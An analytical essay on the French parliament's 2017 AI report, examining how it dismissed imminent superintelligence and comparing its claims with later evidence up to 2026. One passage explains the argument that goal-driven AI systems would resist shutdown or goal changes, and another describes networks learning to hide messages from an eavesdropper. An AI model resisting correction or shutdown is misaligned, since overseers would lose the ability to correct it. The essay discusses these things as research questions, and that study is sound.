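# The French parliament's 2017 report on artificial intelligence and its view of superintelligence, the singularity and AI risk

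## The report, its authors and the debate it entered

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (2017) was the first general study of artificial intelligence (AI) by the French parliament's science office. Its rapporteurs, the members who investigated and wrote it, were Claude de Ganay of the National Assembly and Dominique Gillot of the Senate. Over some 270 pages they cover the history of the field, the state of French research, and legal and economic questions, and they end with fifteen proposals. They judge that AI brings mostly benefits and that people can identify and master its risks. They dismiss as a fantasy the imminent arrival of a superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses humans in practically all intellectual work, but they leave open whether one could arrive in the long term. Researchers in Oxford, Berkeley and a few other places, several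 of whom the rapporteurs had gone to meet, were by then treating that long-term possibility as a reason to start technical work at once.

A 1983 law created the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST), a joint body of deputies and senators. It studies in advance complicated scientific and technical questions that may come before the legislature. Before the 2017 report, it had dealt with robots and the law, big data in farming and drones over nuclear sites, but never with AI as a whole.

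The Senate's economic affairs committee asked for the study on 29 February 2016. About two weeks later AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, completed a 4–1 win over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which the rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, took as proof that the request was timely. OPECST had appointed them in May and approved their feasibility study on 28 June. Hearings began in September, and the 2017 elections forced the work to stop at the end of February. That left a little over six months, which the rapporteurs call very short for such a subject, and they describe the result as exploratory work for others to continue. OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017. The rapporteurs acknowledged a single disagreement at that meeting. Gillot wanted to consider levying social contributions on machines that replace workers, and de Ganay did not.

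The rapporteurs had so little time that they had to narrow their subject. They sorted it into nine fields and gave priority to five: public research, private research, philosophy and ethics, politics and law, and education. Economics took second place. They thought medicine deserved a report of its own, so it appears mostly in examples. They left out defence because the regulation of military AI is largely an international matter and because they expected secrecy to keep the relevant information from them. Both reasons are sensible, but the omission excluded weapons, the one application that AI researchers had already asked governments to ban. The researchers had done so in an open letter of July 2015 with more than a thousand signatures, which the rapporteurs mention mainly as a source of confusion in the public debate.

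Each of the three adjectives in the title has a specific meaning. *Maîtrisée* ("controlled" in the official English version) means that the technologies should be as safe, transparent and fair as possible. *Utile* (useful) means that AI should respect humanist values and benefit everyone, after a broad public debate. *Démystifiée* (demystified), unlike the other two, rests on a factual claim that the public's reluctance to accept AI comes largely from unfounded catastrophist visions. Gillot chaired the national council for scientific and technical culture, and both rapporteurs saw spreading knowledge as a civic duty. They write in their introduction that they want to share knowledge to reassure the public. That aim is honourable for an educator but more awkward for someone assessing a risk, because it presupposes that the assessment will be reassuring.

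### Whom the rapporteurs heard

For the feasibility study, the rapporteurs consulted eight people, all from French institutions. They included Raja Chatila, a roboticist who then directed the Institute for Intelligent Systems and Robotics in Paris. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Pierre and Marie Curie University, chaired the ethics committee of the national research centre CNRS and in 2017 published a book whose title calls the singularity a myth. Laurence Devillers studies emotion in speech and how people interact with robots, and her 2017 book has "myths" and "fantasies" in its subtitle. Each of these three appears at least three times in the list of people heard, and de Ganay and Gillot quote all of them on the limits of machines.

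The rapporteurs met researchers who worried about advanced AI, visiting each once. In December 2016 they went to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and met Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. They state twice that they also met Bostrom, but his name is missing from the list at the back of the report. The next day they visited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In January 2017 they travelled to the United States, where they visited the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit near Boston that funds research on the risks of powerful technologies. They also met Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at Berkeley, and visited OpenAI, then a non-profit just over a year old, where they were received by Jack Clark, its head of strategy and communications.

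De Ganay and Gillot did not ignore the other side of the debate, but they may not have known it well. They describe the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a unit of the University of California, Berkeley, founded in 2016 and headed by Russell. The institute is an independent organisation founded in 2000; Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The rapporteurs were also suspicious of the money behind the other side. When de Ganay presented the findings to OPECST, he asked whether Elon Musk and the big American technology companies were emphasising the danger of human extinction to distract from more immediate problems such as privacy and the use of personal data. The rapporteurs left the question open and gave Musk and the companies the benefit of the doubt.

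De Ganay and Gillot also heard from a French group that went further than any of the foreign researchers. The Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), which registered its statutes in July 2015, considered research towards superhuman AI illegitimate and dangerous and wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. They found that its president, the engineer Cédric Sauviat, spoke coherently, but that his analyses were excessive or even unfounded. They were most struck that France seemed to be the only country with such an association, which they took as a symptom of public anxiety.

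### The terms of the dispute

The rapporteurs use "weak AI" for systems that do particular tasks, such as playing Go, translating a text or recognising a face. Strong AI would be a machine whose general intelligence equals or exceeds a human's. The philosopher John Searle used the same terms for a different question, whether a program could ever have a mind or only simulate one, and the rapporteurs sometimes switch to his meaning. A superintelligence would far surpass human intelligence in general, which strong AI need not do.

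An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The rapporteurs also use this term loosely. They name the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil as the chief propagator of "this existential risk", although he looks forward to machines overtaking humans and predicts human immortality.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. The report raises it by quoting Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and whom the rapporteurs trusted. LeCun told his audience at the Collège de France in February 2016 that in a few decades, when people may be able to design really intelligent machines, they will have to work out how to align the machines' values with human moral values. De Ganay and Gillot add that the question is a long-term one but is worth asking today. They concede more here than the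 tone of their pages on superintelligence suggests.

De Ganay and Gillot define the singularity as the name that writers and AI researchers have given to the passage from weak to strong AI, a threshold that technology either crosses or does not. In a footnote, they quote the British mathematician I. J. Good, who they say described the singularity in 1965 without naming it. Good, however, described a process in which machines design better machines. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however brilliant, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one than people can, and the better machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

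Good's intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing process that begins when a machine crosses a threshold. The explosion and the rapporteurs' singularity could each happen without the other. A machine might reach general human-level intelligence and then improve no faster than human engineers managed to improve it, which would be the rapporteurs' singularity without Good's explosion. Or a machine might become very good at designing AI systems while remaining poor at most other things, and the acceleration could start before anybody had built a strong AI in the rapporteurs' sense. An argument that machines are still far from general human intelligence therefore bears directly on the singularity but only indirectly on the explosion.

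The footnote also ends with Good's remark that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make. It leaves out the condition he attached in the original, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Alignment research is more or less the study of that condition.

### The open letter of January 2015

De Ganay and Gillot open by criticising a letter that, in their account, suddenly brought AI into public debate in January 2015 by warning of its potential dangers. Some 700 people signed it at first, mostly scientists and heads of companies, and more than 5,000 had signed within a year. The rapporteurs find it striking that no serious argument (*aucun argument sérieux*) supported this first warning about a presumed risk of *dérive malveillante*, roughly "malicious drift". They say the alert fed irrational fears even without justification or proof.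 They make this criticism in the synthesis and again in the introduction, and Gillot repeated it to OPECST on the day of the vote.

De Ganay and Gillot kept that wording in the short French summary of March 2017, but the English summary, which followed in April, is harsher. In *Toward a Controlled, Useful and Demystified Artificial Intelligence*, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) write that there was "no scientific basis or serious argument" behind the warning. The denial of a scientific basis is new, and the warning now concerns "malicious misuse and dangers of AI", where the French mentions only malicious drift. The English summary also gives the letter a title, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", which was also the title of a research paper attached to the letter. A foreign reader who looked up that title could easily conclude that the rapporteurs had read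 the paper and found no serious argument in it.

The letter and the paper need separate treatment, because the charge fares differently against each.

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute. It is four paragraphs long and mild in tone. Its signatories observe that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effects on society will probably grow. They hold that the possible benefits are huge, and they recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, so that the systems do what people want. Some 160 pages after attacking the letter, the rapporteurs quote its central sentence: given AI's great potential, it is important to study how society can gain the benefits and avoid the pitfalls. The signatories do not mention superintelligence, extinction or machines turning malicious. They also do not ask for a code of conduct for researchers, although the rapporteurs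 say this was part of the letter's purpose.

The charge is correct that the letter contains no serious argument for a risk of malicious drift, but this is a weak criticism because the letter doesn't assert such a risk. The people behind it are also hard to portray as alarmists from outside the field, since Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose AI textbook de Ganay and Gillot call unequalled, both signed it.

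Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the paper. It runs to about a dozen pages, at least half of them on practical subjects, including forecasting the effects of automation on jobs, liability for accidents with self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They divide the engineering work of making AI robust into four areas. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validity means checking that the specification was the right one, since a system can meet it perfectly and still do harm. Security means resisting deliberate manipulation. Control means that people can still correct a system if they find something wrong once it is running. The rapporteurs' own chapters cover many of the same subjects, including liability, employment, security and emergency stops.

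Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then apply the four headings to much more capable future systems. Under the heading of control, they argue that a system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from completing the task. Being switched off or having its goal changed would prevent it, so the system would tend to resist both unless its designers found a way to build it differently. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to bear malice towards humans. The three researchers do not claim that such systems are close. They cite a panel of AI researchers from 2008 and 2009 whose members were on the whole sceptical about an intelligence explosion but thought that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile.

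The complaint that there was "no serious argument" is wrong about the paper. One can find its argument weak, since it takes up a paragraph, relies on earlier theoretical work (some of it Bostrom's), and assumes that future systems will pursue goals with some consistency, which was open to doubt in 2015. The complaint that the warning came without proof is more justified, because the three authors had no experiment in which an AI system resisted being switched off. But they were proposing a research programme, and a lack of results is a normal reason to propose one.

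The rapporteurs' complaint applies much better to the remarks by famous people that newspapers were repeating at the time. They quote two of these remarks. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race because slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete. Bill Gates said that machine intelligence would be strong enough to be a problem in a few decades, but he gave no reason in the words they quote.

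## Why the rapporteurs called an imminent superintelligence a fantasy

De Ganay and Gillot write that it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible. It seems to them just as unreasonable to say whether it is imminent or exactly when it will arrive, because nobody can demonstrate this scientifically. They consider a superintelligence uncertain in the long term, but call the threat of one in the short term pure fantasy (*relève du pur fantasme*).

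The rapporteurs are less consistent elsewhere. In a heading a few pages earlier, they concede that the singularity may be a long-term risk. In proposal 13, on what the public should learn about AI, they write that the arrival of strong AI remains unlikely, without giving a time limit. Someone who read only the proposals would take away a stronger claim than the analysis supports. The rapporteurs also never define "short term". They come closest when they remark that nothing guarantees the ability to create a superintelligence in the coming decades, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody will create one.

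Just after calling an imminent superintelligence a fantasy, the rapporteurs cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who thought it impossible to predict when strong AI would arrive. It is odd to hold both views, since superintelligence is even more powerful than strong AI, and if nobody can predict when strong AI will arrive, there must be some room for early dates as well as late ones.

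It is possible to hold both views consistently. A doctor may not know when a disease will be cured but still be sure that it won't happen this year, because no candidate drug has reached a trial. The doctor knows of steps that must come first and roughly how long they take. The rapporteurs' position is coherent if they knew of similar steps between the AI of 2017 and a superintelligence, but only some of their arguments provide that kind of knowledge.

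### Failed predictions and false prophets

The rapporteurs begin with the field's record of unmet promises. They quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, who observed in 2004 that people had been promising intelligent computers for half a century. Alan Turing had predicted one by the end of the twentieth century, but nothing like HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*, had appeared. In 2001 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, blamed his colleagues for neglecting central problems such as common-sense reasoning in favor of commercial uses of neural networks and genetic algorithms.

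Ray Kurzweil is their main example of a prophet. They report that he extrapolates from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to machines that rival human intelligence by 2020 and overtake it in 2045. But their own footnote gives his 2020 forecast as computers with a processing capacity comparable to the brain's, which is a forecast about hardware. Kurzweil's usual date for a machine as intelligent as a person was 2029. The footnote also lists his forecasts that self-driving cars would be the norm in 2033 and that humans would be immortal in 2042, and any date for the singularity looks less credible beside them.

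De Ganay and Gillot turn from immortality to transhumanism, a movement that wants to use science to overcome human limits, including suffering and death. They liken it to a religion with Kurzweil as its chief prophet, and they insist that AI must not become an act of faith. Raja Chatila told them that ideologies lie behind such talk and that their proponents want to erase the differences between human and non-human. The rapporteurs call all this a chimera or a smokescreen. Transhumanism does have a connection with AI risk, since Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But whether people could lose control of a machine does not depend on whether anybody hopes to live for ever. The rapporteurs partly recognise this, because they add that people may ignore real problems in the short term by mistaking them for science fiction.

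A run of failed predictions mostly shows that the forecasters were bad at forecasting, and they have underestimated AI as well as overestimated it. The rapporteurs recall that Go had seemed too subtle for a machine to win until AlphaGo did. Minsky's explanation also looks worse now, because the neural networks he counted as a distraction became the basis of AlphaGo and of nearly everything important in AI after it. Gérard Sabah, a member of the French Academy of Technologies, gave the rapporteurs better advice when he said that detailed forecasts are difficult and risky in both the short and the long term.

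### Calculation, understanding and the Chinese room

The rapporteurs also write that people who fear a catastrophe forget that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation, and that they leave out emotions and the intelligence of the body. Here De Ganay and Gillot are arguing against computationalism, the theory that the mind is an information-processing system and that thinking consists in applying rules. They side with its critics, among them Hubert Dreyfus, the mathematician Roger Penrose and above all John Searle.

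In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a catalogue of rules. Chinese speakers outside pass in written questions. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other strings of characters, which are good answers. To those outside, the room seems to contain somebody who speaks Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it also handles symbols by their shape alone. He concluded that running a program, however good, cannot be enough for understanding, and that a machine that passed Turing's test by conversing like a human would not thereby have a mind.

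The best-known reply is that understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper, not to the person alone, just as no single brain cell understands French. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules, leave the room and still not understand a word. Philosophers have not settled the matter.

Whether Searle is right hardly matters for the rapporteurs' purpose. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and denies only that there is understanding behind them. His argument is therefore compatible with forecasts of very capable machines. If he is right, a superintelligence would still outperform everybody, but it would understand nothing.

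The Chinese room argument is also hard to reconcile with the rapporteurs' own verdict that it makes no sense to deny the possibility of strong AI. One page after giving that verdict, they describe the argument as an attempt to show that AI can only ever be weak AI, and say they are receptive to it. The two statements are compatible only because the rapporteurs have switched from Searle's meaning of "strong AI" to their own.

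The sociologist Dominique Cardon made a related point to the rapporteurs. He thought the temptation of strong AI was anthropomorphic, because some people project specifically human ways of reasoning onto future machines. This is a good objection to Terminator, and also to the view, common in the same pages of the report, that a machine would need emotions, a body or self-awareness before it could match human intelligence. Chatila told the rapporteurs that a machine as intelligent as a human would first need to perceive itself, and that machines lacked an understanding of what their actions meant. Human intelligence may work that way, but AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol at Go without perceiving itself or understanding what its moves meant.

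No test result can refute Searle's argument, because it assumes a machine that passes the test. For the same reason, it gives no evidence about when a superintelligence might arrive. The charge of anthropomorphism is nearly as hard to refute by testing. Hubert Dreyfus's philosophy, by contrast, had consequences for engineering. He held that human skill depends on bodily know-how that nobody can write down as rules, so he expected rule-based programs to hit a limit. They largely did, but engineers then got round much of the difficulty by training networks on examples instead.

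### AlphaGo and the limits of the field

The rapporteurs' argument is stronger when they describe what the machines of their day could not do. De Ganay and Gillot write that AlphaGo may be the best Go player of all time, but it cannot talk or tell a cat from a dog, as any human beginner at Go can. Laurence Devillers thought the comparison between human and machine was invalid from the start, because a hundred engineers were behind the machine. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan pointed out that a supermarket calculator outperforms the clever people who once did sums by hand, and nobody calls it intelligent. He did not think that finding new ways to automate particular problems amounted to building a superintelligence.

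In July 2016, Yann LeCun asked why anyone should believe in a moment of rupture at which machines become superior, when they would simply grow more intelligent and easier to use. He said many of the disaster scenarios came from people who did not know the field's current limits. Chatila listed some of those limits. Results in robotics and AI mostly held in narrow, well-defined settings. Robots could not build up a general working knowledge of their surroundings, take the initiative or understand the effects of their own actions, and researchers largely did not understand the principles that would let them do so.

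This is the rapporteurs' best argument, and the one that supplies missing steps. It fairly described AI in 2017. Its weakest part is Devillers's point about the hundred engineers, since none of them could have played Go at anything like AlphaGo's level. The example of the cat and the dog is also weaker than it looks, because other programs could already tell them apart in photographs. AI still lacked a single system that combined such abilities. There is also no obvious reason why progress along LeCun's gradual path would stop at the human level.

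The rapporteurs also included some evidence against their view. Stuart Armstrong warned them that strong AI might come sooner than expected, and they quote him without replying. They then describe an experiment that Martín Abadi and David Andersen of Google published in October 2016. Two neural networks had to exchange messages that a third, eavesdropping network could not read. The two shared a secret key but had no preset cipher, and through training they learned to encrypt messages so that the receiver could decrypt them and the eavesdropper mostly could not. The rapporteurs add that Google's translation system seemed to have developed its own internal language, though Google's researchers warned that the interactions inside such networks are hard to describe.

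Neither result is evidence of when strong AI will come. The task in the encryption experiment was tiny, and the networks found a cipher because the training rewarded them for it. But both results matter to an argument that strong AI isn't imminent because steps towards it are missing. Shortly before these passages, de Ganay and Gillot admit that nobody has a satisfactory theory of why deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, works as well as it does. Without such a theory, nobody could say with much confidence where deep learning would stop working.

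### The machines of 2026

AI has since advanced beyond Go. A single general-purpose language model can now talk, describe photographs, write software and prove theorems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention gold-medal results at the world finals in competitive programming, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. In 2017 the rapporteurs had quoted Jean-Gabriel Ganascia on the clichés about AI's string of failures, and his list included theorem proving, translation and the understanding of language.

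The exam is closer to the example of the cat and the dog. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five strong models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five best of the 18 models tested still answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average of the best five fell to 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

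So the old example no longer works, but a smaller version of it does. A model that contributes to research mathematics may still sometimes miscount mugs. The selection method makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary easy questions, but the inconsistency is real, and Sabah had expected AI's methods to give "robust and reliable" products. The human lead is hard to find on text alone. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to advertise that ordinary people beat every model. It has dropped that claim, although its human score of 83.7 per cent came from only nine people.

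Such tests consist of short questions, unlike most intellectual work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it measures performance on longer tasks. Skilled people do each task first, and the time they take serves as the measure of its difficulty. METR then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. Roughly, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is *h*, the task length at which its chance of success is one half.

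*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which suggests that the best models were becoming too capable for those tasks. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

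The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length adds little difficulty for a machine, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore easy to achieve, but the recent growth lies beyond that range.

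A sceptic who shares LeCun's view could argue more strongly from METR's choice of tasks. METR draws them mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and success that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier, and models do worse on messy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For the same models at 80 per cent success, he calculated that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is very large, but he was comparing real work with an extrapolation, so his figures count against the forecasters who use METR's chart more than against what METR measured.

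AI models are also weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design tasks, however, models had improved over a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

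No machine yet far surpasses people in practically all intellectual work, so the rapporteurs' forecast has held for more than nine years, on any ordinary reading of "short term". Their reasons have held up less well. In 2017 they could point out that machines lacked speech, common sense and the ability to recognise everyday things. A sceptic today has to point to weaknesses in consistency, fine visual detail, messy work and judgement, and machines are improving in at least some of these areas.

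### Augmented intelligence

The rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, say they were convinced instead by the idea that AI would extend human intelligence. Greg Corrado of Google told them at the company's headquarters that "augmented intelligence" was a more accurate name than artificial intelligence, and Rob High of IBM spoke of tools that extend human thinking. The researcher Jean-Claude Heudin imagined a kind of third hemisphere for the brain. The rapporteurs had wondered whether big technology companies emphasized the risk of extinction for their own ends, but they did not ask whether a company that sells AI tools might also have reasons to call them harmless extensions of their users.

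Their evidence came from chess. François Taddéi, who directed an interdisciplinary research centre in Paris, told them that a human and a machine working together could beat either one alone. They concluded that this team, which players call a "centaur", was still stronger than any machine, and they extended the claim to Go. That could be true for a while, because a person can help by noticing when the machine is wrong. As the machine improves, its errors become rarer and harder to spot, and a person who overrules it will more often do harm.

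Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the general claim in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone, so AI did augment them, but it did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The combination showed losses on decision tasks and looked more promising for content creation, which few of the experiments covered. These experiments predate the present models, and better-designed teamwork might change the result. Still, they contradict the rapporteurs' rule in the situation the rapporteurs took from chess, where the machine is already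 the better player.

The rapporteurs considered augmentation a more likely prospect than strong AI. In AI research, however, augmentation may lead to strong AI. People who use AI to build better AI are already running an early form of I. J. Good's loop, with humans still involved. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study METR published in November 2026 of how far this had gone at the AI company Anthropic. It reports that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most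 informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

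## What the report proposed, and its use of the Asilomar principles

The rapporteurs grouped their fifteen proposals under the three adjectives in the report's title: controlled, useful and demystified. Five aim to keep AI under control, including a charter for AI and robots, emergency stops and a national institute for AI ethics. Six aim to make it useful, mostly through money, training and opportunities for French research. The last four aim to demystify it, on the reasoning that if the danger of superintelligence is a fantasy the public believes in, the state should correct that belief.

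### Fear as a burden on research

De Ganay and Gillot argue that the need for social acceptance constrains AI research fairly strongly, which they attribute in particular to catastrophist images. They cite opinion polls as evidence. In January 2017 the government announced that 65 per cent of French respondents worried about AI, compared with 36 per cent of the British and 22 per cent of Americans. The rapporteurs trace the French figure to an IFOP poll in which 65 per cent worried about the growing autonomy of machines and 67 per cent thought AI could improve people's well-being. In an Odoxa poll, 49 per cent saw AI as an opportunity and 50 per cent as something to fear.

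The polls show that many people were uneasy. The rapporteurs plausibly suggest that science fiction and the public debate contributed to this, but they cite no survey that asked. The only poll that included a reason for the unease found a different one. In January 2017, IFOP found, for the French data protection authority CNIL, that 64 per cent saw algorithms mainly as a threat because of the personal data they accumulate. The rapporteurs share this sober, short-term worry.

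The report also names no project that public fear had stopped or delayed. Researchers described more mundane obstacles to the rapporteurs: three-year doctorates, insecure careers and heavy administration (a complaint Gillot thought debatable). Stéphane Mallat of the École normale supérieure told them that for several years every graduate of its specialised master's courses had left France immediately.

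The philosopher Bernard Stiegler read the IFOP survey the opposite way and found it reassuring that people saw digital technology as both a remedy and a poison. He thought the poison was prevailing for the moment. The rapporteurs replied that this could not be demonstrated. That is fair, but they don't demonstrate the contrary either. They only expect that national and international vigilance will keep the balance favourable.

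As further signs of anxiety, the rapporteurs list the AFCIA and Jacques Attali, an economist and former presidential adviser. The AFCIA demanded a worldwide legal ban on AI research, and the rapporteurs mention that its website used stills from *Metropolis* and *The Matrix* as wallpaper. Attali called for a moratorium on AI technologies at the end of 2016. The rapporteurs do not give his reasons for the call, which surprised de Ganay. The same list includes the two open letters of 2015, one asking for a ban on autonomous weapons and the other for more safety research. Someone could easily accept one of these four demands and reject the rest. The idea of a pause later gained wider support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months, and Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, both signed.

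The rapporteurs admit that some of the fears that came with the internet in the 1990s proved partly legitimate. They give the millennium bug as an example of an unfounded fear and recommend pondering it. It is a poor example because programmers spent years and a great deal of money repairing software before 1 January 2000, and people still argue about how much those repairs did to prevent failures. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the fear was baseless.

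### Schools, campaigns and advertising

Proposal 12 would add AI and robotics to computing lessons in primary and secondary schools, where these lessons were mostly optional, and would train the teachers. Proposal 13 would reach the general public through communication campaigns, educational television and an international fair, since Europe had nothing like the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Proposal 14 would prepare people for the practical effects of automation, so that workers could view the coming changes positively. De Ganay wanted to go further and hold a debate about what kind of society people wanted.

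In Proposal 15, the rapporteurs call for vigilance about "spectacular and alarmist" uses of the idea of AI. As a first step, they suggest that the advertising industry's self-regulator check advertisements and that companies adopt a non-binding charter against using "AI" as a marketing label. They also want journalism schools to teach students to present the subject in a balanced way. The advertising measures are the best part of the proposal because people who exaggerate hopes for AI usually have something to sell, and these measures address exaggerated hopes as well as fears.

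There is a good case for all this, since more than half of the respondents in the CNIL survey did not know exactly what an algorithm was, and those who knew more about algorithms trusted them more. People who imagine AI as a hostile android will misjudge both credit-scoring programs and the long-term risk. The Future of Life Institute, in its own list of myths about advanced AI, also calls evil or conscious robots a myth and says the real worry is a competent machine with the wrong goals. So the two camps agreed that films mislead people, but disagreed about what the public should be told instead.

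Under Proposal 13, the public should learn that progress in AI is above all beneficial, that the risks can be anticipated and controlled, that strong AI remains unlikely, and that AI does not compete with people. The first two are defensible judgements. The third is a forecast on which researchers disagreed, and it goes further than the rapporteurs' own analysis. A campaign on these lines would teach one side's answer to an open question alongside how neural networks work, so someone who fully understood the technology and still worried would count as uninformed.

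*La faute à l'algo*, the television programme the rapporteurs chose as a model, shows that an alarming premise is compatible with good teaching. It is set in 2098, after algorithms have taken control of society. Its 23 six-minute episodes, broadcast on the channel Nolife, covered subjects from algorithmic transparency to virtual currencies.

Proposal 1 applies the same outlook to law. The rapporteurs warn against constraining AI research too tightly by law and prefer European or international rules to national ones. They also reject extensive use of the precautionary principle, which they say would go against the scientific spirit and make France lose its place in the international competition. They have a point about a ban in one country, which would mostly have moved researchers to another. But the precautionary principle that has been in the French constitution since 2005 is milder than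 the version they reject. It covers only the environment, and where damage is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, it obliges the authorities to assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures. Applied to AI by analogy, it would have meant more study and perhaps some monitoring.

The rapporteurs are also more open to law in their last proposal than in their first. They fear that law will do harm in research, but say that possible remedies for alarmist talk about AI could draw on existing "legislative or ethical" regimes, with respect for freedom of expression. The measures they actually name for such talk are voluntary.

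Some of the proposed teaching has been introduced, including a compulsory course in digital science that French pupils in the first year of the general and technological lycée have taken since 2019. Fear of AI persists, however. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) describes a Public First poll for Politico in which 62.3 per cent of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the six Western countries surveyed, only Germany and Spain had clearly lower figures, so the French no longer look like the exception that the 2017 polls suggested. The earlier polls did not include this question, so they can't be used to establish a trend. Still, the French had by then had nearly four years to try ChatGPT and its competitors, and this had not calmed them as the rapporteurs expected knowledge of AI to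 do.

### The twenty-three principles

The rapporteurs were surprised by how many organisations in Britain and the United States were working on the ethics of AI, often with private money, and devoted about fifteen pages of the report to them. The longest quotation in those pages is the complete list of the Asilomar principles.

The principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar in California from 5 to 8 January 2017. The site was chosen to recall a 1975 meeting there, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering after pausing some of their own experiments. The organisers of the 2017 conference collected recommendations from earlier reports, which the participants amended and voted on. Only those with at least 90 per cent support were kept. By the time de Ganay and Gillot wrote, 846 researchers in AI and robotics and 1,270 other people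 had signed the principles. The rapporteurs call them a reference guide for the ethical development of AI.

Most of the list fits their programme well. The signatories want safe systems, explanations for judicial decisions, respect for privacy, shared prosperity and no arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five principles fit less well. The original groups them under the heading "Longer-term Issues". The French translation omits this heading and changes the principles in several places.

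| Principle | Official English | French version in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | avoid "strong assumptions" about upper limits on future AI | avoid assumptions (*les hypothèses*) about maximum capabilities |
| 20 | manage advanced AI with "commensurate" care and resources | with considerable (*considérables*) care and resources |
| 21 | risks "must be" subject to efforts in proportion to their "expected impact" | risks are (*sont*) subject to efforts suited to their supposed impact (*impact supposé*) |
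| 22 | strict controls on systems that "recursively self-improve" | rigorous controls on systems that develop themselves infinitely (*à l'infini*) |
| 23 | develop "superintelligence" only for widely shared ideals and all humanity | the same for overdeveloped intelligences (*intelligences surdéveloppées*) |

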